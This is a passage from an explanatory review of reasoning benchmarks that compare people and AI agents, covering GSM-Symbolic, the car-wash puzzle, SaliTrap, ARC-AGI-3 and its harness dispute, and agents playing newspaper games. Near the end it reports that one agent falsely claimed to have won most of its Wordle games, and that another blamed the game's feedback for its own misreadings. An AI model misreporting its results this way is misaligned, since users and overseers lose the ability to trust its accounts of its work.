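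*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied a milder version of this idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. It turned 100 of the benchmark's questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. All 50 variants of a question require the same steps, so a model that can reason through the original should do equally well on them.

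Researchers tested 25 models on 5,000 variants of existing questions, made by changing the names and numbers. The score of Google's Gemma2-9B varied by more than 12 percentage points from one set of variants to another. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the variants, which could mean that some of the originals were in the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

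The largest drops in performance, of up to 65 per cent, came when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. A problem about counting apples might mention, for example, that some of them were small. The researchers suspected that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

The result for new names and numbers has since lost much of its force. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models, all of them open-weight (available for anyone to download and run). Fifty variants of one question are not fifty independent questions, so their analysis allows each template its own level of difficulty. In simplified form, they fitted

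log-odds of a correct answer = template's difficulty + a × variant + b × digit load

where "variant" is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. The digit load adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so the numbers 10 and 1,000 give a load of 1 + 3 = 4. If a is clearly negative, altering the question made it harder.

Without the digit load in the formula, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Once the formula accounted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four formats.

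No single explanation accounts for all the GSM-Symbolic results. Tokenisation may contribute for some models, because it splits larger numbers into more pieces, and other models seem to lose track of which number belongs to which object. The reanalysis did not cover the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the result for those still stands for 2024 models. Memorised templates would explain that result well, since nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. A charitable reader might make the same mistake by assuming that the author had a reason for mentioning the small apples.

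Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used an even simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style.

On average, GPT-4o gave the right answer 65 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43 per cent, while most models scored below 20 per cent. Accuracy varied greatly between versions of the puzzle. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

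To find the cause, the researchers kept the description of the family but asked instead how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models were right nearly every time, including some that had never solved the original problem. The number of girls is also M + 1, so the difficulty can't come from tokenisation, the addition or working out that Alice is a girl.

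It seems more likely that these models could work out the family relations but often gave a ready-made answer instead, and that irrelevant details influenced which they did, than that they had no grasp of the situation. If they couldn't see the family from the brother's position, which is the remaining difficulty, they shouldn't be right almost every time about one family and almost never about another. When the better models answered correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too. Adding that Alice is female, which "she" had already made clear, raised the average scores.

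A later revision of the paper found similar swings in the reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Neither the sibling study nor the reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic covers a leading model of 2026. The nearest thing to an update is an observation in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one GSM8K question wrong, though people get it wrong too.

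### Walk or drive to the car wash?

Early in 2026 a new puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

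The question soon had systematic results for both models and people. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to the models that his company, Opper, offers to software developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose "walk". He then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
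|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

A survey company asked 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5 per cent chose the correct answer, "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that. The question therefore failed as a test that people pass and models fail, because more than a quarter of the people got it wrong and five models always got it right.

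Some of the correct answers also rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single attempt because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further attempts, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Readers can tell that Sonar's correct answer was lucky only because Wunderlich published the reasons along with the scores.

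Tokenisation can't explain the failure, because the question contains only ordinary words and one small number. Perhaps the models read the question charitably and assumed that the car was already at the car wash, since otherwise nobody would ask. One user of GPT-5.2 reported that the model switched to "drive" when told that the car was at home.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this more carefully on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts per condition. The model scored 0 per cent on the question alone. Adding a user profile that included the car's model and where it was parked raised the score to only 30 per cent, so an innocent assumption about the car's location can't be the main cause of this model's failures. Telling the model to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action raised the score to 85 per cent, even though the prompt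 didn't say where the car was.

The results therefore best fit a memorised template in which a short distance means walking. Sonnet 4.5 had the knowledge to see the problem but usually used it only when something made it state the goal first. In one of Wunderlich's runs, it recommended walking after mentioning that the user might need to drive the car into the wash. Other answers look more like a failure to understand the situation. Opper's published raw results include one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, in which walking lets the user "easily transport your car to the wash".

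*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that the remedy is fragile too. The model was right in all 100 attempts when its only prompt was the instruction to set out the situation first. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right 30 per cent of the time with one version and never with another. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses could therefore give opposite answers to the question.

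The original question has now lost most of its value. In a later run published by Opper, Sonar Pro, which can search the web, answered "drive" and quoted the 71.5 per cent figure from the human survey, so it had evidently found an article about the test.

New questions of the same type avoid that problem. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 of them in 20 categories. Examples include whether to walk or sail to the dock where your boat is to be repaired, and whether to search online for help or phone the provider when your internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3 per cent, and answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly in every run. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning scored 70.7 per cent, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7 per cent. The eight models averaged 40 per cent on questions like the one about the boat, which were among the hardest.

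These figures need some caution. Tang describes ten runs per question but also counts 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The percentages for single categories also fit three runs better. He had no formal human baseline. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every run, which may mean that the models share a weakness or just that the questions are faulty.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, the largest collection of these puzzles. Each of its 1,145 items asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. For example, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill up an electric car at a petrol station, or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model passes only if it points out that the task is impossible and doesn't also produce a plan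 for it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8 per cent of the items, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and eight of the twelve models passed fewer than 30 per cent. The models did worse as the quantity of irrelevant numbers in an item increased.

These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers kept items that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it passed (adversarial selection). The strict scoring also counts cases where a model noticed the problem and still did as the user asked, which looks more like excessive obedience than a lack of common sense.

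Wu and colleagues concluded that the models have the necessary knowledge but the misleading question suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied, and asked again without the misleading framing. More than 90 per cent of the answers were then correct. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already shown in those cases that they knew about the problem. It also provides little evidence about the items on which a model never mentioned the trap, which the paper puts at 31.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Better evidence for the conclusion comes from the full benchmark, where an instruction to check first whether the task was possible substantially raised the scores of the two models that received it.

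### How long the puzzles lasted

| Puzzle | Published | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | About nine years |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | About two years, if the September 2026 scores are right |
| "Alice in Wonderland" | June 2024 | At least until the first reasoning models; no 2026 results |
| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | October 2024 | Never held for GPT-4o |
| GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant clause | October 2024 | Held for the models of 2024; no 2026 results |
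| Car-wash question | Early 2026 | Five models always passed the first systematic test |
| SaliTrap | July 2026 | Best score so far 54.8% |

Any single puzzle now stops catching models out within months, but models still fail measurably often on puzzles of the same general type. On SaliTrap, the best model of spring 2026 still failed nearly half the items. Its successors may do better, as newer models did on SimpleBench, but the SaliTrap paper has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases and suggests that they are getting harder to find. Epoch AI also suspects that AI systems would catch many of them during a longer task, which would matter for agents, but it gives no measurements.

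A failure rate of 45 per cent is far from reliable failure. A doubter could select only the items that every current model fails, such as the three in BrainBench, but would then need to show that people pass them and that the next model will fail them too. Wu and colleagues tested no people on SaliTrap, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores. The car-wash survey is a reason not to assume that people would score close to 100 per cent.

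## Can agents work out an unfamiliar game as people do?

Everyday-reasoning puzzles resemble problems that are common in a model's training data, so memorised answers can make it fail some questions and pass others. The ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019, uses puzzles that contain no words and should resemble nothing in that data. It is the most developed attempt at a two-sided test. It has had three versions, because ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs it, aims to keep releasing new ones for as long as it can find a gap between human and machine performance.

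### Puzzles made of coloured squares

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid has a blue shape somewhere in the middle, and each second grid has the same shape resting on the bottom edge. Given a new grid with a red shape near the top, most people would move it to the bottom. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People need about 30 seconds per task on average.

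The tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, basic ideas like the fact that objects hold together and persist, or that one shape can lie inside another. Chollet chose this restriction to control for prior knowledge, because a model's store of facts gives it little advantage on puzzles that require only ideas everyone has. Each task also has its own rule and only a few examples, so there is little to memorise.

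*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the list of core knowledge is incomplete, because several tasks involve logical operations such as AND and OR, which aren't on the list. The paper also argues that the tasks share a very specific structure, since each has a single correct answer and the solver has to find the simplest rule that fits. If so, a program could do well by searching through simple rules without being able to do much else.

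The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used brute force to combine operations from a hand-written library, and solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks. Programs of this kind dominated for another three years, while language models that answered without extended reasoning did badly. In the 2024 competition, test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering, raised the score to 53.5 per cent.

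In December 2024, ARC-AGI-1 stopped being a convincing example of a test that people pass and language-model agents fail. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, had scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, but ARC Prize had withheld the test puzzles and considered the result a real advance in adapting to new tasks.

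ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. More than 400 people tried the tasks, and people take about five minutes per task on average. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits each team's computing power, scored 24 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the leading entries as refinement loops, which propose a solution, check it and try again.

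By July 2026, sixteen months after ARC-AGI-2 was released, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on it and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize suspects that part of this progress comes from training, deliberate or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still grids with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

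Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with its next action. ARC Prize gave its human testers the same information. The player therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried not to copy existing video games. As a rough test, they considered two of their own games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

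To exclude lucky wins, ARC Prize tested its games with random players and rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. This is a version of the crude-solver check, since random play involves no understanding of the game. ARC Prize exempted tutorials, and random play solves the first level of the public game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the older puzzles.

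In the public game cd82, the player has a container and some paint, and the top left corner of the screen shows a pattern. No text on the screen explains how to play. By pressing each key once or twice, a player can discover that one key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. It is harder to work out that the pattern is the target and that the way the container is facing determines which side takes the paint. The player therefore has to turn the container to suit the target before dipping it.

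Eight of the eleven people who tried the game cd82 completed all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. By its fourth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had found out what the first key did, and by its sixth it had seen what the paint did. It never connected the two findings, and it scored zero.

People found cd82 easier than most of the games. ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, and people completed every level in 145 of them (42 per cent). ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game solved it. Many of the games don't meet the strict definition of a two-sided test, which requires most people to pass, if passing means completing every level.

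### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently the player learns as well as whether it wins. For each level that an agent completes, the basic score is

(h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level on their first attempt by how few actions they used, and takes the one in the middle. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions:

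| Actions by the agent | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% in principle |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's explanation of the formula, but an official run would never get that far. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The agent in this row would be stopped after 50 actions and score nothing for the level.

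An agent that beats the baseline can earn at most 115 per cent for a level, which prevents one clever shortcut from dominating the result. The formula in the technical report limits h ÷ a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent, but the report's explanation and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so in a game with five levels the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and one and a half times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

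(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.444) ÷ 15 = 18.9%

The score for each game is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, which in this example is 6 ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all but the last of five levels can score at most 66.7 per cent, however quickly it plays. The final result is the average over all the games.

The original, harsher rule used the second-best person as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100 per cent. ARC Prize changed both in April 2026, after finding that a lucky early choice could set the baseline in at least one level, and that a player who beat the baseline's speed on every level but one still scored below 100. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

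Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that completes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as humans scores 25 per cent. An agent that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and completes no levels in the rest also scores 25 per cent. Only the first has shown that it can work out all the games, and its weakness is how much exploring it needs.

The launch comparison, "humans 100 per cent, AI below 1 per cent", also mixes two measures. As The Decoder pointed out at the time, it compares the share of games that people can solve with the machines' efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would get 48 per cent if scored the same way as the machines, which is still far above the machines' results at launch. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary written in the summer for The Algorithmic Bridge, was therefore probably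 wrong to claim that humans reliably score over 90 per cent.

The score also doesn't depend on how long an agent reasons between moves, because only moves in the game count as actions. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a learner needs. The number of moves is a reasonable proxy for that, but it doesn't measure how much computation the agent used.

### The first failures

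The launch scores were close to zero. The highest score first published was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the revised report of 20 April, after the change in scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, followed by Gemini at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and Grok-4.20 at 0.10.

A much simpler program, StochasticGoose, had done better in a trial competition the previous summer, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It had no language model, only a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it mostly searched for winning moves by trial and error. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that some early games rewarded systematic searching.

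In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tried to explain why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18 per cent. It wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare these strategies with the models' recorded reasoning in 160 runs, and checked the findings by hand. The default set-up didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the analysis of that model uses separate runs in which it was prompted to describe what it was doing.

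The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out what it meant for the game, as Opus 4.7 did with the container and the paint. In another game, cn04, Opus found the right way to rotate and place a piece. It then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal, and mistook meaningless changes in the top row for progress.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and scored zero. In other runs, models drew on Tetris, Pong and Frogger. This error resembles the many wrong answers to the car-wash question that came from memorised templates, although here the trigger was visual. The designers had kept words and familiar symbols out of the games, but a row of coloured blocks could still resemble a game the model knew.

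Sometimes a model completed a level despite misinterpreting how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake did not matter. The next level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and Opus did not complete it. It scored 2.04 per cent for the game. The first of the seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight, so perfect play on that level alone would have earned no more than 3.6 per cent.

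Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect and then went back to suggesting that the game might be Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi.

### How much of the failure came from the harness?

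By July scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. In some games Opus 5 translated what it saw into algebra, including equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

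Five days later, OpenAI argued that Sol's low score was largely due to the harness. ARC Prize had kept its harness simple, with no tools or special features, so that it could compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Bigio and Sanders, describes two effects of that choice. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it began deleting the oldest moves.

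Sol could still see recent moves and its own brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind the moves, so it had to interpret the game afresh at every turn. A person in the same position would forget what they had been thinking after each key press and have only a few brief notes to go on.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

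OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the settings, which other developers can also use. The result also changes how we should read ARC Prize's error analysis, because the harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's apparent failures to learn by discarding its reasoning after every move. Without that reasoning, a model will struggle to build a theory of the game or carry a lesson from one level to the next. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for mistaking ls20 for Breakout.

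An earlier result had also suggested that memory mattered. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own past moves. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but stayed at zero on another game, bp35. ARC Prize reasonably took the contrast as evidence that harnesses designed around particular games don't generalise. But the result also shows that the model could do more than its score with the plain harness suggested.

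Memory didn't explain the whole gap. Even with its reasoning retained, Sol scored lower on the public games than the 48 per cent OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, and the private games are harder. In July 2026 people still had an advantage over OpenAI's best public result, though a much smaller one than their advantage over the 7.8 per cent score.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also raised the possibility that ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If so, part of the difference in scores between Sol and Opus 5 came from how ARC Prize had connected to the models.

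### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the simple set-up the Standard harness. In it, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that testers can't read, and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran each harness at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The prices are for the whole test, to the nearest thousand dollars:

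| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

In a like-for-like comparison, Astra therefore scores 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. Many reports instead set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8, which compares a new model that keeps its reasoning with an old model that loses it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises those reports and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

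More thinking raised the score a lot on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter, where Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web. The extra thinking on the Standard harness probably mainly helped the model reconstruct what it had already worked out. It also saved money there, because a model that thinks harder needs fewer moves and ARC Prize pays for each request.

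ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In the failed runs in the spring, models had seen what an action did but, unlike Astra, could not fit it into an account of the whole game.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. This figure must describe the Provider Adapter runs, because an agent that beat the human baseline on nearly every level could not score as low as 62.7 per cent. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried.

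People no longer learn these games in fewer moves than agents do, but they still learn them far more cheaply. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game across the test's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $14 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Which score should count?

A defender of the lower score can say that remembering is part of the task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report published shortly before the release, lists memory among the new capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to require. On this view, a system that needs outside software to preserve its thoughts lacks one of the abilities being tested. The Next Web makes the related point that the 99.9 per cent score came from an assembled system rather than from the model alone, which is what is on sale.

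That argument is reasonable for claims about models but much weaker for claims about agents, because an agent is a model together with its harness. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them. It preserves the model's own reasoning, and the human testers kept all of theirs. It therefore helps the model use its own ability rather than substituting for it. So 99.9 per cent is the better estimate of what an agent built on Astra can do, while 62.7 per cent is better for measuring Astra's progress over earlier models.

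Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI more generally of "benchmaxxing" its launch figures, or repeating evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. The accusation is somewhat convincing for the results that OpenAI revised after publication, but less so for ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize ran both versions itself, explained the difference and published the full table on launch day.

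OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is correct on the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence, noting that it had said at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove this. The games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of most problems outside a game.

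These limits are real, but they also applied in March, when ARC Prize presented the low scores as evidence of what AI lacked. The technical report argued that a model's reasoning remains tied to the domains it has trained on. Astra's results count against that claim, unless OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games. The report also said that machines were far from adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation", but small games with fixed goals don't test for such innovation. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported at the launch that Chollet had said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards general intelligence.

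### Results since Astra

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's results page, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists four further models above 97 per cent. It also shows that many current models still fail almost completely. All dates are in 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
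| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored about ten points lower than Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-2 but 95 points lower on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps learning a game by playing it requires something that solving a static puzzle does not. The scoring rule would also exaggerate a moderate difference in ability, because it squares the efficiency and gives most of the weight to later levels, which an agent can reach only by completing the earlier ones. The harness could matter too, since the list doesn't make clear which harness produced each score, and some of the gap may come from weaker models running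 without retained reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 is still evidence that Claude Haiku 5.5 learns unfamiliar games badly. It no longer supports that claim about language-model agents in general, because the best agent score rose from half a per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months.

ARC Prize began planning a successor before these results. TBPN Digest (2026) reported in March that work on a fourth version had begun and that a fifth was planned, with about one release a year if progress justified it. OnPageNews reported in April that the foundation was hiring someone to lead the fourth (*Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark*, 2026). The November results page still covers only the three existing versions.

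After Astra, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Both are harder to score than a game with a fixed goal. They may also suit a two-sided test poorly, because most people have never improved an AI system and few could produce an innovation in a 90-minute session. If the next version measures such abilities, ARC Prize may have to drop its requirement that ordinary people find the test easy.

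## Which ordinary tasks on a screen or in the physical world do people still do better?

Everyday tasks are messier than the small games of ARC-AGI-3. Without special training, people file expense claims while new messages arrive, fry eggs that keep cooking while the cook thinks, and push plugs into sockets they can barely see. Several research groups have turned tasks like these into tests for agents.

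One way to diagnose an agent's failure on such a test is to imagine a person working under the agent's constraints, such as seeing one still photograph per minute and having to type every movement in advance. If the person would also fail, the agent's vision, speed, memory or interface probably caused the failure. If the person would still pass, the agent probably has a weakness in reasoning.

### Questions for someone with a browser

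GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 466 questions that require web browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. Each has a short answer that a program can check. To give an invented example, a question might require identifying the bridge in an attached photo, looking up the year it opened, and finding the population of the nearest town at the first census after that. This is easy for a person with a browser, but one wrong step makes the answer wrong. At launch, people answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins 15 per cent.

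GAIA is a less informative test of the agents of 2026. The answers to 166 of its questions have been public since its launch, so an agent that searches the web may find an answer instead of working it out.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested current agents on a newer set of everyday requests. They grouped more than ten million requests that people had made to AI assistants and built 100 tasks from the largest groups. A typical task involves nearly 200 files, some out of date. In November 2026 GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9 per cent.

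The scoring is strict, so these scores can look low for everyday tasks. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that everyone at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant is shown as open in an old listing but, according to an email, is closed for a private party. The user also asks which files settled the budget and timing questions. Across all models and harnesses, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name the files.

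The pass rate for this task shows that agents often leave out part of what the user asked for. A person could easily make the same omission, so it doesn't show that people are better at choosing restaurants. To find out whether the remaining 37 per cent is a gap between people and agents, a tester would need to give people the same files and mark them by the same rules.

### Newspaper games

An early study of agents using a screen came from the Bank for International Settlements. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) tested agents on three games from the New York Times website, which they assumed people find easy.

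One was Wordle, in which the player has six guesses at a five-letter word. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile marks a letter that isn't in it. Three systems attempted the same 63 puzzles:

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Claude with Computer Use, operating the website itself | 17 |
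| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a chatbot, with a screenshot of the board after each guess | 34 |
| OpenAI's o1, with the same kind of screenshots | 50 |

The researchers judged that o1 played about as well as a skilled person when it received exact feedback instead of pictures, so its main problem was reading the pictures. It misread less than 2 per cent of the tile colours, but a game with four guesses shows 20 tiles. At an error rate of 1 per cent per tile, about 18 per cent of such games would contain at least one misreading, compared with the 21 per cent of its games that o1 failed.

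In seven of its 13 failures, o1 misread the colours of the tiles and then said the feedback was wrong. It didn't recover because it didn't check its own reading. A person with poor eyesight might also misread a tile, but would probably look again when the clues contradicted each other.

Claude with Computer Use had more basic problems. When the website rejected a word, Claude didn't delete it, so the game ignored its later guesses. In 42 of the 63 games, it wrongly claimed to have won. Poor vision alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a person with blurred vision would seldom claim to have won with a rejected word still on the board.

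The other two games are less informative about reasoning. In one, the player has to name 52 people from photographs, and Claude named 37. Some of its errors were on people who became well known after its training data ended in April 2023, and many human players would probably miss some of the names too. In the other, the player places historical events on a timeline. Claude knew the correct order, but once the timeline held several events, it kept dropping new ones too low with the mouse. It also failed to notice when the next event appeared.

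These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Scores on short desktop tasks suggest that problems with clicking, deleting and reading the screen seldom stop more recent agents.

### Short tasks on a desktop computer

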